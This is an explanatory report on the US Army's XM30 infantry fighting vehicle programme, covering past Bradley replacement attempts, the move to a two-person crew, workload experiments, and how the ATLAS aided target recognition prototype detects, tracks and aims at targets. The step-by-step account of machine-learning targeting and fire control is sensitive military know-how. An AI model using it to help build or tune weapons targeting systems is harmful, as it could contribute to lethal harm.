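# AI for targeting and navigation in the XM30, the US Army's planned replacement for the Bradley

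## What is the Army replacing, and what did it ask AI to do?

The US Army plans to replace the Bradley, the tracked infantry fighting vehicle it has used since 1981, with the XM30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle. An infantry fighting vehicle carries infantry into battle and supports them with its own weapons. The Army plans to reduce the crew from three in the Bradley to two in the XM30, and wants artificial intelligence (AI) to help them find targets and steer. General Dynamics Land Systems and American Rheinmetall are competing to build the XM30. Until June 2023 the Army called the programme the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV), and most of the documents behind the request for AI use that name.

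The Army published that request on 1 July 2022. It was a formal request for proposals, a document in which a government buyer sets out what it wants and invites bids, and it covered the vehicle's detailed design and prototypes to test. *Army releases formal RFP for the OMFV detailed design and prototype build* (John, 2022) lists the terms: up to three contracts, up to 11 prototypes from each winner, and 120 days for companies to reply. According to Shephard's *GDLS is "on track and on schedule" to deliver the first XM30*, General Dynamics expected to deliver its first two prototypes in July 2026, four years after the request.

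The Army's interest in AI for the vehicle became public on 12 October 2022, when Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman told the annual conference of the Association of the U.S. Army that AI-enabled targeting and navigation were both "absolutely essential" for it. At the time, Norman directed the Next Generation Combat Vehicles Cross-Functional Team, the Army group that works out what its future armoured vehicles must do. He has since joined General Dynamics Land Systems. *Army seeking AI for targeting, navigation aboard Bradley replacement* (Demarest, 2022) reports that Norman also said that what the Army wanted at first was feasible, that the Army had already demonstrated it in the field under rigorous conditions, and that later versions should be able to take in technology that was still maturing.

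Demarest's report gives no named trial or figure for either claim. The Army had, however, tested Bradleys modified to run with two crew members, which soldiers were manoeuvring at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, Norman's predecessor, said in Breaking Defense's *Two Men & A Bot* (2020) that the crews got around obstacles, looked out for threats and engaged targets without becoming overloaded. His account is some evidence that two soldiers can operate such a vehicle. It is weaker evidence for the AI, because he gave no count of the targets that software found or missed, and the modified Bradleys were there to carry the control stations for an experiment with robotic vehicles. In 2022, then, the public had Norman's word that the technology was ready, and he was the officer responsible for requesting it.

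### The Bradley's limits

The Army designed the Bradley late in the Cold War for a war on the plains of Europe. It wanted a vehicle that could deliver infantry and then stay to fight beside them, so the Bradley has a 25mm gun, a crew of commander, gunner and driver, and seats for seven soldiers in the back. An infantry squad has nine soldiers, so a platoon has to divide three squads among four vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV) Program* (2021) describes this as a problem for command. The XM30 will not solve it, because it is to carry only six soldiers in the back.

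The Army's main complaint is the Bradley's lack of capacity for further upgrades. An armoured vehicle has limits on the space under its armour, the weight its engine and suspension can move, and the electricity it can generate. Every upgrade uses up some of each. Roth (2019), in *Bradley replacement promises to take a technological leap into the future fight*, reported that the Bradley had no reserve left of any of the three. Coffman told the same Army magazine that four major upgrades had taken the vehicle "really to its limit".

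In Iraq, according to some accounts that the Congressional Research Service cites, Bradley crews were so short of power that they routinely switched off some of their electronics to run the jammers that protected them from roadside bombs. The Army also had trouble fitting the Bradley with an active protection system, which detects incoming rockets and missiles and destroys them before they hit. Target-finding software would also draw on the vehicle's limited power, because it needs cameras, thermal sights and computers.

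Another argument for replacing the Bradley was the Army planners' prediction that adversaries would overmatch it within a decade, which appears in Army Futures Command's May 2020 memorandum, *Updated Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV) Characteristics*.

The Army is still improving the Bradley, even if the vehicle is described as having "no reserve left". Kimmons (2020), in *OMFV adopts new path forward from lessons learned*, put planned spending on the newest version, the A4, at $915 million between fiscal years 2020 and 2026. That money pays for work on the powertrain and the electrical system, among other things, so the Army can evidently regain some power by replacing enough of the vehicle. The U.S. Army's *Army announces contract awards for OMFV* (2023) uses the phrase "physical and economic limits", which is probably the fairer description. The Bradley was also still in demand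 in 2023, when Ukrainian troops were leading assaults with it.

### Earlier attempts to replace it

Army planners began thinking about a successor before the Bradley was fully in production. In May 1980 they invited about 220 people from industry and government to a one-day conference on vehicles for the mid-1990s. No effort since then has put a replacement into service.

The most expensive was Future Combat Systems, which the Army introduced in 1999 as a family of networked vehicles and aircraft, some of them uncrewed. Its designers assumed advanced sensors would show soldiers the whole battlefield, so the vehicles could carry less armour and hit targets beyond the line of sight. Several critical technologies did not perform as hoped. The Army kept changing its requirements, the industry-led management was complicated, and costs rose by a quarter. Defense Secretary Robert Gates in effect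 cancelled the programme in 2009, when the Army had spent $21.4 billion and the work was still in preproduction.

The Ground Combat Vehicle followed at once. A review in 2010 found that it relied on too many immature technologies and had too many requirements to be affordable. It ended in 2014, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion. In 2015 the Army started a set of industry studies called the Future Fighting Vehicle, because after two cancellations it was in no hurry to begin another full programme.

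The first OMFV competition failed faster and cost far less. In March 2019 the Army asked companies to deliver a finished sample vehicle by 1 October that year. Companies complained that they had to meet about 100 mandatory requirements in 15 months, including that two vehicles fit in one C-17 transport aircraft. BAE Systems, which makes the Bradley, dropped out in June. The Army disqualified Rheinmetall and its partner Raytheon after they failed to get their vehicle to the proving ground in Maryland on time. That left only General Dynamics, and the Army cancelled the competition in January 2020. Kimmons reported that the Army lost about $23 million, which Lt. Gen. James Pasquarette presented as learning "early and inexpensively".

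This history gives some context for Norman's insistence that the AI was feasible. Coffman had blamed the failures of Future Combat Systems and the Ground Combat Vehicle on requirements that nobody had checked against "the realm of the possible", so an Army team asking for AI in 2022 had good reason to say that its requirements were feasible.

Sources disagree on how many times the Army has tried to replace the Bradley. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service called the OMFV the third attempt, after Future Combat Systems and the Ground Combat Vehicle. It treated the 2019 OMFV contest and its restart as one programme and left out the Future Fighting Vehicle studies. Roque, in *Industry set to weigh in on US Army's latest OMFV plan*, called the 2020 restart the fourth attempt. She did not list the other three, but the number works if the cancelled contest counts as one of them. In 2026 National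 Security Journal called the XM30 the sixth named programme. Its list adds the Future Fighting Vehicle and the older Armored Systems Modernization scheme. It also counts the OMFV as a separate failure, which is hard to defend because the XM30 is the OMFV under a new name.

### From the restart to two prototypes

The Army reopened the competition in February 2020 on easier terms for bidders. It took on most of the early cost and asked for rough digital designs before anything was built. It also divided the work into five phases: settling the strategy and requirements, preliminary design, detailed design, building and testing prototypes, and production. It replaced the mandatory requirements with nine "characteristics" in order of importance, from survivability to training. When the Army invited bids for the concept designs that December, Roque reported in *US Army's OMFV solicitation calls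 for innovative proposals* that Coffman did not want to fix any requirement before he had to.

On 23 July 2021 five companies won contracts for those designs, worth about $299.4 million in total. *Army announces contract awards for OMFV Concept Design Phase* (John, 2021) lists them as Point Blank Enterprises, Oshkosh Defense, BAE Systems, General Dynamics Land Systems and American Rheinmetall Vehicles. The Army had judged them on how they would turn a broad characteristic into a specification and how they would use simulation to show that a concept could become a working vehicle. *US Army chooses competitors to design infantry fighting vehicle replacement* (Defense News, 2021) describes the plan for the next 15 months. The companies would show the Army their concepts, and the Army would run them through models, revise its requirements and send these back. The cycle would repeat at least once.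 Coffman thought the greatest danger was changing the requirements after that point.

This process led to the July 2022 request, which drew on all five companies' designs. The Army received five bids. On 26 June 2023 it chose two, though it had left room for three, and renamed the programme XM30 the same day. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 27, 2023* (2023) lists $812,575,723 for American Rheinmetall and $768,655,633 for General Dynamics, or about $1.58 billion together. Both contracts have a fixed price and run to December 2027. At the time, the Army planned to pick one winner near the end of fiscal 2027 and equip a first unit in fiscal 2029, three years later than it had hoped in 2019. Decisions since 2024 have changed the process for choosing the winner.

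### What the Army required and what it hoped for

In Army requirements, "must", "shall" and "will" normally mark what a designer has to do, and "should" marks what the Army would like. Between 2018 and 2020, one of the ideas that matter most here went from a requirement to a wish, and another went the other way.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army's preliminary requirements in 2018 were that the vehicle must be able to run under remote control with its crew outside, and that it "should eventually" manage with a crew of no more than two. AI appeared only among the technologies for which the vehicle needed spare capacity, along with reactive armour and directed-energy weapons. In the memorandum of May 2020, the crew limit became firm. Each vehicle "will be crewed by no more than two Soldiers" and must remain operational after the infantry have climbed out. Remote operation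 became something the vehicle "should" allow. The need for AI comes far more from the crew limit than from remote operation, because of how three people divide the work today.

The memorandum does not mention AI, target recognition or automatic driving, but it does require room for them. The vehicle "must" have the growth margins and open architecture for rapid upgrades to its sensors, protection and command systems. An open architecture has published interfaces, so the Army can replace software or a sensor without rebuilding the vehicle around it.

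At first, even the firm requirements were open to change. Roque reported that the July 2020 draft solicitation treated everything derived from the nine characteristics as non-mandatory. Breaking Defense read the same draft as requiring a two-soldier crew, but noted that the Army could drop that requirement if enough companies objected. The Army raised target recognition in a March 2021 request for information, a non-binding inquiry to industry. According to the notice in SAM Daily (2021), a listing of federal contract notices, the Army asked about weapon systems that could "aid target recognition while manned or unmanned" and share what they found with neighbouring vehicles.

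The July 2022 solicitation is the key document for what the Army requested, but only part of it is public. DefenseScoop's *Army’s Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle program entering next phase* quotes its description of the mission. The vehicle is to manoeuvre through the enemy's security zone and provide protection and direct fire "while manned or remotely operated". In close combat, it is to detect and destroy targets from farther away than the enemy can. It must also generate information, including target data, and pass it to soldiers on foot, other vehicles and command posts. AI could serve all of these purposes, but neither the quoted passages nor the Army's announcement of the solicitation mentions it.

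The solicitation's details are in its attachments. HigherGov's *Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV) Request for Proposal (RFP) W56HZV-22-R-0026* (2023) lists two attachments that contractors must comply with: one on the vehicle's architecture and a classified specification. Under the official notice, *Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV) Request for Proposal (RFP) W56HZV-22-R-0026* (2022), companies could get the controlled documents only by requesting them and having a certificate for handling military technical data. Only firms with a security clearance for their premises could get the classified ones. The Army had amended the solicitation seven times by April 2023, and it released the last three amendments only on request.

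So nobody outside the programme can check whether the Army set a minimum share of targets the software must find, a limit on false alarms, or a distance the vehicle must drive by itself. Norman's phrase "absolutely essential" makes it likely that the specification covers both functions in some form, but doesn't show how demanding it is. A vehicle could meet a weak requirement with software that helps its crew very little.

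### The three functions the Army named in 2023

Dan Heaton, a spokesman for the team that Norman directed, gave the clearest public list of planned features in 2023. In an email quoted in Popular Science's *The Army’s next armored troop transport will have AI target recognition*, he wrote that the XM30 would have waypoint navigation, target recognition and advanced fire control when first fielded, all meant to ease the mental load on its crew of two.

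In waypoint navigation, a person sets points on a map and the vehicle steers itself between them. Aided target recognition (AiTR) is software that finds and labels possible targets in sensor images for a human to judge. Heaton expanded the abbreviation as "Artificial Intelligent Target Recognition", but "aided" is more informative because it indicates that a person does the judging. Fire control means the sensors, computer and motors that aim a weapon once somebody has chosen a target. These functions can overlap. Breaking Defense described systems that analyse the camera feeds, alert the crew to a threat and swing the main gun towards it, while a person still decides whether to fire.

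Heaton used the word "intelligent" only for target recognition, while Norman had also spoken of AI in navigation. The difference may only be loose wording, but it is a reason not to assume that all three functions use the same kind of software or are equally new. A vehicle can follow map points with a satellite receiver and fairly conventional steering software, but getting past a ditch that is not on the map is much harder.

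Heaton's list is also a spokesman's statement of intent, and it differs from the features the Army publicly set for its two contractors the same summer. *New Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle prototype contract awarded to two vendors* (Reinsch, 2023) lists those features as two crew members and six passengers, a 50mm cannon, a remote turret, anti-tank guided missiles, a hybrid-electric powertrain, and the latest sensors and fire control. Fire control is the only one of Heaton's three functions on that list.

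The Army was relying on the open architecture for anything beyond the first version. Heaton admitted that the Army did not know which technologies would emerge or how soon they would be ready for a combat vehicle. It planned to keep software independent of hardware so that it could install better targeting software in vehicles it already owned.

### What "optionally manned" means

"Optionally manned" in the programme's old name means that the vehicle can operate under remote control while its crew is somewhere else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* (2026). The vehicle's own crew would control it after dismounting, as European Security & Defence's *Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle* (2021) explained, and the Army expected the same crew to run separate ground robots and drones as well. Journalists have sometimes explained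 the name by the vehicle's extensive automation, as Breaking Defense (2022) did. Automation would make remote control easier, but neither requires the other. A vehicle can be driven remotely without any AI, and the target recognition that Norman asked for is meant to work with two soldiers in the hull.

Removing the crew from an XM30 would not by itself make it an autonomous weapon. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A remotely controlled XM30 would not meet that definition as long as a soldier at a screen picks the target and decides to fire, but one with a full crew aboard could meet it if the Army ever let the software do both.

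The Army seems to have become less committed to operating the vehicle without a crew. In July 2021 it described a vehicle "designed to operate with or without a crew", as the commander chose. By 2024 the Defense Department was saying that the XM30 is designed to operate with a crew and "may operate without" one.

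## Why does a crew of two need the help?

In a Bradley, one soldier drives, one shoots and one commands. The U.S. Army field manual *Mechanized Infantry Platoon and Squad (Bradley)* (2010) lists their duties. The driver steers by the terrain and looks for "hull-down" positions, where the ground hides everything below the turret. The gunner searches for targets and operates the turret's weapons as the commander directs. The commander also finds targets, points the gun in roughly the right direction and gives the order to fire. Meanwhile, the commander has to keep the vehicle in its place in the platoon, navigate, watch a digital map and send reports.

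The jobs overlap, especially in looking for the enemy. The driver helps spot targets and watches where the rounds land. The driver still has both duties in a newer Army job description, copied in *MOS 19C Bradley Crewmember Duty Descriptions*. The gunner helps with the radio and navigation.

When a Bradley has only two people left in it, the manual has the gunner take over as commander. This can happen whenever the infantry fights on foot, because the platoon leader, who commands one of the platoon's four Bradleys, usually gets out with them, leaving a gunner and a driver. The Army therefore has long experience with two-person crews, but with fuller crews in other Bradleys nearby. In an XM30 platoon, every vehicle would have a crew of two.

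Breaking Defense reported that the modified Bradleys the Army tested in 2020 had a gunner and a driver but no separate commander. If the XM30's crew divides the work in the same way, most of the tasks left without a dedicated crew member are the commander's.

| Task in an engagement | In a Bradley | With only a gunner and a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and finding cover | Driver | Driver |
| Aiming and firing | Gunner | Gunner |
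| Watching all round for the next threat | Commander, with help from both others | Nobody full-time |
| Choosing the target and ordering fire | Commander | Gunner, while also aiming |
| Navigating and keeping formation | Commander, with help from both others | Driver, while also steering |
| Radio reports and the digital map | Commander, with some help from the gunner | Whoever has a free moment |

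Breaking Defense's *OMFV* (2020) cites the French tanks of 1940 as a warning. Many had a driver and one soldier in the turret, who had to spot the enemy, aim and load. Most German tanks split the turret work among three men and consistently outfought the French tanks, even though some of the French tanks had better guns and armour. The comparison is a little unfair to the XM30, because modern guns can reload mechanically. Fighter jets and attack helicopters also manage with one or two people, thanks to long training and expensive equipment.

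The Army estimated the effect of having one fewer crew member while it was developing the Bradley's forerunner. In *Crew Station and Skill Level Assessments for the MICV/ARSV Turret* (Bauer and Walkush, 1976), two Army researchers broke three combat scenes into timed steps, first with a commander alone in the turret and then with a commander and a gunner. Both versions also had a driver in the hull. In the platoon leader's vehicle, the lone commander took 27, 48 and 54 seconds from first contact to the first strike on the target. With a gunner, the times were 23, 41 and 38 seconds. The time available for observation changed much more. In the second scene, a defence against a counterattack, it rose from 13 seconds to 53 for the two men combined.

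Bauer and Walkush concluded that a commander alone in the turret would spend 40 to 50 per cent of an engagement operating weapons. With a gunner, the commander could spend nearly all of it observing and communicating. Their times were staff estimates, not measurements from real crews. Still, they suggest that the third person matters more for watching than for shooting, so removing that person leaves more work for the XM30's target recognition than for its fire control.

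### What the Army gains and loses

A smaller crew allows a smaller vehicle, which is cheaper, lighter and harder to hit. Armour is heavy, so removing a seat saves weight or allows thicker protection around the remaining ones. Fewer people are also at risk if the vehicle is hit. A platoon of four XM30s would need eight crew members instead of twelve.

According to European Security & Defence's *XM30 enters prototyping phase* (2025), the XM30's unmanned turret allows the crew to be cut from three to two. The turret no longer needs seats, but someone still has to do the work of the people who sat there. The smaller crew also helps make room for the six infantry soldiers in the back.

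The most obvious loss with a smaller crew is one person to keep watch. Vehicle crews have traditionally put their heads out of the top to look around, which exposes them to enemy fire. The XM30's crew will sit beneath an unmanned turret and depend on cameras and screens for most of its view. This is safer, but a display fault could leave two people with very little idea of what is around them.

Some of the other losses are harder to see in a short test. Under the Bradley manual, the infantry squad provides any guard the vehicle needs against enemies on foot and helps with maintenance. The driver looks after the hull and the gunner looks after the turret. An XM30 crew would have one person fewer to look after about as much machinery and more electronics. Rest is also a problem, because when one of the two soldiers sleeps, the other has to watch the screens and listen to the radio alone.

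The infantry can make up for part of this while they are aboard. Under the 2020 draft request, one of them was to have access to the vehicle's sensors and be able to assist the crew. But the crew loses that help when the infantry get out to fight, which is often when the crew is busiest.

### Experiments with two-person crews

Coffman said that the Army had been studying smaller crews since at least 1991, and that by 2020 the technology was good enough to make them practical. He described the software as a "virtual crew member" that would share the driving, gunning and commanding with two humans. Industry sources were less confident. One told Breaking Defense that two people would be overwhelmed by decisions however much AI the Army added, and another called the requirement high-risk but achievable with time and money. General Dynamics had built its 2019 vehicle for a crew of three that could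 shrink to two as automation improved.

The Army first tested crew arrangements in simulators. According to the U.S. Army's *3rd virtual experiment informs future manned-unmanned teaming missions*, 30 soldiers tried them in a video-game environment and gave the engineers feedback. The Army then held a field experiment at Fort Carson in 2020, using two modified Bradleys called Mission Enabling Technologies Demonstrators. *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) describes their all-round cameras, touchscreens and remotely operated turrets with 25mm guns. Each demonstrator carried six soldiers, two to run the vehicle and four to control a pair of robotic vehicles.

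The evidence on two-person crews from Fort Carson comes from only four soldiers. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports gunnery scores from the experiment, and three of the four crews scored between 600 and 685 out of a possible 700. These crews fired the robots' guns by remote control, so their scores don't measure how well two people operate a Bradley in combat. The paper also reports no three-person crew for comparison.

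In questionnaires, the demonstrators' drivers rated their trust in the cameras and other awareness systems at an average of 52 out of 100, and the gunners rated theirs at 43. Faults in the displays made it harder for soldiers to know what was happening around them. Soldiers in the experiment did many tasks by hand and were slow to use the new technology, even after substantial training. Brewer and colleagues attributed this partly to the equipment, which was new to the soldiers and early in development.

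The Army's conclusion was more cautious than Coffman's. *Soldiers Stress Test the Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Aliotta, 2022) reported that a two-person crew could shoot, move and communicate, but that technology had to reduce the crew's mental burden during long operations. One sergeant at Fort Carson had similarly told Lacdan that two people could handle the extra work, but that the frantic pace of working with the all-round cameras made the robots hard to operate.

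A second experiment in Texas in 2022 was three times as large, with six demonstrators and 12 robotic vehicles in four platoons. Soldiers from the 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry, used them against another cavalry unit playing the enemy. The Army collected performance data and soldiers' opinions for about five weeks, but engineers had not yet analysed them when Aliotta wrote his article, which gives no result for the two-person crews.

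Alongside these field experiments, the Army's Crew Optimization and Augmentation Technologies (COAT) research programme looks for ways to help smaller crews. Texas A&M University's *ISEN research advances human artificial intelligence synergy for combat vehicles* (2021) describes COAT tests in which people drove military vehicles around eight courses at Camp Grayling, Michigan. Each course tested a different part of driving, and the researchers compared helmet-mounted displays with displays mounted in the vehicle. The university announced no results. The tests focused on how drivers see out of the vehicle. More automation was planned for later work, so they did not address whether software can replace a crew member.

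*Use of Crew Augmentation Techniques to Reduce Combat Crew Size* (Anderson, Bryant and colleagues, 2024) sets the goal that a smaller crew should perform at least as well as the original crew. Testing that requires a direct comparison with a crew of three, whose standard has been rising. In 2024 the Army created a specialist job for Bradley crew members, who had previously been infantry soldiers who also had duties outside the vehicle. At least one armoured brigade then recorded higher gunnery scores, according to Army Times' *New MOS training sees dramatic improvement in Bradley gunnery* (2025). The improvement came from people concentrating on one job, with no new automation. A fair test of the XM30 would compare its crew with a Bradley crew that has this training.

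### Soldiers try the XM30 design

The Army's first publicised crew experiment on the XM30 itself took place in a simulator at the Detroit Arsenal in September 2023. Soldiers from a company of the 5th Cavalry Regiment played both the two-person crew and the infantry in the back. According to Heaton (2023), in *Soldier touchpoint supports XM30 combat vehicle program*, the Army wanted to know which tasks a passenger could take over. Engineers interviewed the soldiers after each mission and compared how well different crew arrangements met the mission's goals. That comparison is close to the one that matters most, but Heaton gave none of the results.

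In January 2024, a dozen soldiers from Fort Riley, Kansas, spent two weeks at the same site with full-size mock-ups of possible designs. *Soldier touchpoint guides XM30 design* (Heaton, 2024) reports that they timed how long a team took to get out of different layouts and discussed the rear ramp's shape, engine access for repairs, and where to put the screens that show soldiers the outside. They also discussed comfort, because infantry may sit in the back for hours before they have to fight.

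Both companies got this feedback before they started building prototypes, when changes are cheapest. Heaton named no change that resulted from the trial, so it is unclear what they altered. Most of the topics he described concern the infantry more than the crew. The trial is therefore poor evidence that two people can run the vehicle, though it may well have led to a better ramp.

### The 2025 request for AI crew stations

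In 2025 the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center asked industry for crew-station technology for its next armoured vehicles, with replies due by 8 June. This was a request for information under COAT, so companies were not bidding for a contract and the XM30 programme did not have to use anything they offered. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army to rely heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) in crew stations* reported that some of the new capabilities could reach vehicles within two years.

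The Army wanted voice assistants that could tell the crew about threats, carry out spoken commands and automate tasks. A driver could ask for information while keeping both hands on the controls. The Army also asked for "soldier-guided adaptation" of target recognition. The software would track people, vehicles and aircraft across several colour and thermal cameras, whether its own vehicle was parked or moving. The name implies that soldiers could correct or adjust the software, but the published description doesn't explain how.

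Another item was wearable sensors to track stress, mental workload, fatigue and distraction as they happen. The Army listed this separately from "crew reduction enablers", which include control stations that can switch between jobs and algorithms that balance the workload or hand tasks to somebody else. If a sensor showed that the gunner was overloaded, the software could move the radio to the driver's station. But in a crew of two, only one other person can take the task, and in an ambush that person is likely to be overloaded too, so the task would have to go to a machine or wait.

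Two years after signing the XM30 prototype contracts, the Army was still asking companies how to make up for the missing crew member.

### Does automation reduce the total workload?

American Rheinmetall's *Why Lynx XM30?*, a page promoting the company's prototype, describes two-soldier operation as "fully enabled" by automation, decision aids and universal controllers. But automation also creates work. The crew has to check that the vehicle is steering sensibly, look at each target the software reports, and notice when either system has stopped working. Automation helps them only if these checks take less attention than driving and finding targets themselves.

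The best published test of this trade-off for a vehicle team is Stevenson (2025), *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, whose co-authors include two specialists from the Ground Vehicle Systems Center. The 240 participants worked in 40 teams of six. Each team ran a simulated convoy of three vehicles, each with a driver and a lookout, and searched for targets such as particular cars or pedestrians. Every team did four 16-minute drives in random order: one with no help, one with self-driving vehicles, one with software that alerted the lead lookout to targets, and one with both kinds of help. After each drive, participants rated their workload from 0 to 100.

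Self-driving helped the drivers. Their average rating for mental demand fell from 52 to 46, and for effort from 50 to 39, although they had instructions to stay alert and take back control if necessary. The lookouts got almost no relief, rating mental demand at about 64 with no help, 63 with target alerts, and 64 with alerts and self-driving together.

Only the lead vehicle's lookout received the alerts, so an average over all three lookouts could hide some benefit to that person. All three also did a separate shape-matching task, without help from software, to stand in for the constant monitoring that soldiers do. Only three of the 240 participants had served in the military, the route was straight, and nobody came under fire. The ratings measure how hard the work felt, which can differ from how well people did it.

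Even so, the difference is fairly easy to explain. Steering is one continuous task, and a machine that does it well can take over nearly all of it. Searching is harder to hand over. The lead lookout still had to watch the surroundings, confirm each target on a tablet and keep up with the other task.

An XM30 crew could have the same problem. Waypoint navigation would mostly relieve the driver, while the person searching and shooting may need the help more. The crew could manage its total workload more easily if the driver could take over part of the commander's old job, such as watching the flanks or answering the radio. But a driver absorbed in a radio call is less ready to take the controls. Thomas Ferris, who works on COAT at Texas A&M, raised this problem in 2021 when he asked how a human would know when to take back the driving.

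The automation also has to be reliable enough for the crew to trust it. The soldiers at Fort Carson who distrusted their equipment and worked by hand got little relief from the automation, and they also had to learn how to use it. Too much trust is dangerous too, because a crew may stop looking for what the software has missed.

The Army may also give the crew new jobs that use up the time the software saves. Its 2025 request included controls for flying several drones from the crew station, and equipment to detect and defeat enemy drones in every direction around the vehicle. A Bradley crew in 2010 had neither job. If two people have to do both while operating the vehicle in combat, they could still have more work than three people had before, even if software fully replaced the third crew member.

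## How does the software find a target?

The XM30's detailed specification is secret, so the best public guide to how its targeting could work is an earlier prototype, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS), which the Army showed to reporters in Maryland on 28 October 2020. ATLAS used aided target recognition to direct a 50mm gun in an unmanned turret, and the Army plans to combine the same three features in the XM30.

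### One engagement, step by step

An engagement begins with a search. On ATLAS, a small round infrared camera on top of the turret turned constantly to scan the battlefield, according to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020). Infrared cameras form an image from the heat objects give off, so they work in the dark without a lamp or radar beam that could reveal the vehicle.

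The images went to a machine-learning program, which for this kind of task is nearly always a neural network, software whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. To train one, engineers run it on images in which people have marked the vehicles and soldiers. They compare its output with those marks, change the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many thousands of times. The trained network can then produce a list of boxes from a new image, each with a position, a label such as "truck", and a score for how well that part of the image fits the label.

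The designers have to choose how high a score must be before the crew sees the box. A low cut-off catches more real targets but produces more false alarms. A high one gives the crew a shorter list but drops targets that are faint or half hidden, and a well-prepared enemy will usually be both. A score of 0.9 can't be taken to mean that the label is right nine times out of ten unless somebody has checked the scores against real results.

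The next component is a tracker, which links the boxes from one image to the next. Without it, the software would report the same tank as a new object in every image. The tracker predicts where each object should appear next, based on its earlier positions and the vehicle's own movement, and matches the new boxes to those predictions. This lets it keep following a truck that passes behind a tree. If two vehicles cross, however, the tracker may swap them and attach the crew's judgement about one to the other.

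The Navy helped build a tracker for the Army's next combat vehicles. Naval Sea Systems Command's *NSWC Dahlgren Division Automates Target Detection and Tracking* (2021) describes how engineers at Dahlgren, Virginia, started work on it with the Army's Armaments Center in February 2020. The tracker was developed from an automated weapon system that the same team had demonstrated on an uncrewed boat in 2018.

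ATLAS showed its detections as a column of still pictures on the left of a touchscreen, and the rest of the screen showed where the gun was pointing. It did not yet rank the detections. A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020), who tried the system, wrote that a later version of the fire control would show the operator which threats were biggest and had to be dealt with first. Ranking threats requires more than the network's score, because a missile team barely visible in the image can be more dangerous than a tank in plain view. The ranking would also affect what the crew does, since a gunner in a hurry will tend to start at the top.

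When the operator touched one of the pictures, the turret turned to point the gun at the centre of the object shown. The gun was therefore aimed at the object before the operator had looked at it through the gun's sight. A vehicle with a separate sight could turn that sight first and leave the gun where it was, which would be safer around civilians and friendly troops.

Next, a person has to work out what the object is and decide whether to fire. The column that the Breaking Defense reporter saw contained dummies of enemy soldiers and vehicles, but also a real pick-up truck. The software had correctly found a vehicle, but whether the truck was a target depended on who was using it, which could not be determined from its shape in an infrared image. The operator could accept the system's proposal, change the settings or break off.

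Fire control then aims the gun. ATLAS recommended ammunition according to the type of target. For infantry, it chose a burst of shells that would explode in the air, and it adjusted the detonation points to the shape of the group. For a vehicle, it recommended a single armour-piercing round. The software also had settings for helicopters and for buildings, where the shell explodes only after going through the wall.

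Aiming the gun is mostly geometry. Suppose a shell takes three seconds to travel 3 km and the target is crossing at 10 metres a second. The gun must point 30 metres ahead of the target, and high enough to make up for the shell's fall. To calculate this, the computer needs the target's distance, which a laser can measure, and its speed, which the tracker can supply. None of this requires AI, and tanks had computers that did it long before they had neural networks.

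Crews do much of this work by hand today. In an Abrams tank, as in a Bradley, the commander points the gun roughly at a target. The gunner then centres the sight on it, selects the weapon, tells the computer which ammunition is loaded, measures the distance with the laser and fires. The crew repeats these steps for each target. According to a caption in an Army video, *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020), crews with ATLAS can engage three targets in the time they normally need for one. Officials at the demonstration declined to tell C4ISRNET how much faster ATLAS was.

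### What became of ATLAS

ATLAS was the targeting part of a prototype that combined several separate experiments. The Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, created ATLAS with the Army's Armaments Center. The touchscreen came from a fire-control project called ALAS-MC, the gun from Northrop Grumman, and the chassis, a Griffin, from General Dynamics. The Army could have put any of these on another vehicle without the rest. In Breaking Defense's view, the touchscreen would improve on existing controls even without the AI, so a good result for the whole prototype would not show how much the target recognition had contributed.

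About 40 soldiers had tried the system by the time of the demonstration, mostly in a virtual-reality copy of its controls, and none had fired live ammunition with it. The Army planned a live firing within weeks. For safety, the operators would sit in a separate vehicle, an old M113 carrier connected to the turret by long cables.

The Army was still testing the technology two years later. The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* (2023) describes photographs from November 2022 of an Abrams with an ATLAS sensor on its turret. The tank was in a five-week exercise in California, where soldiers fought mock battles using lasers to score hits. It also had what looked like an air-conditioning unit on the back, probably for the computers.

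ATLAS caused a public dispute about autonomous weapons in 2019 but did not reach regular use in the years that followed. In August 2025 Mathew Wilson, who leads a related project at the C5ISR Center, said that aided target recognition "has not yet been fielded". Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, reports that Wilson's team was adapting the technology for the small drones that infantry squads carry, after years of research focused on ground vehicles. Norman had said in 2022 that the Army had already demonstrated what it wanted for the XM30. The two statements can both be true, because the Army can demonstrate a technology before ordinary units have it, but a lot of work remains between those stages.

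### Detecting, recognising and identifying

"Finding a target" can mean three things. Detecting an object means noticing that something is there. Recognising it means telling what class it belongs to, such as tank, truck or person. Identifying it means telling which model it is and whether it belongs to the enemy. The Army's terms for the software include detection and recognition but not identification, which fits its plan to leave identification to a person.

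How precisely the crew or the software can identify an object depends largely on how many pixels it covers. Suppose each pixel of a camera covers an angle of 0.05 milliradians. At a distance of 3 km, each pixel spans 15 cm, so a vehicle 2.5 m tall fills about 17 pixels from top to bottom. If the vehicle is hull-down, with only 0.8 m of turret showing, it fills about five. The table also includes a small drone 30 cm across.

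| Distance | Whole vehicle (2.5 m) | Turret only (0.8 m) | Small drone (0.3 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 50 pixels | 16 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 3 km | 17 pixels | 5 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 5 km | 10 pixels | 3 pixels | 1 pixel |

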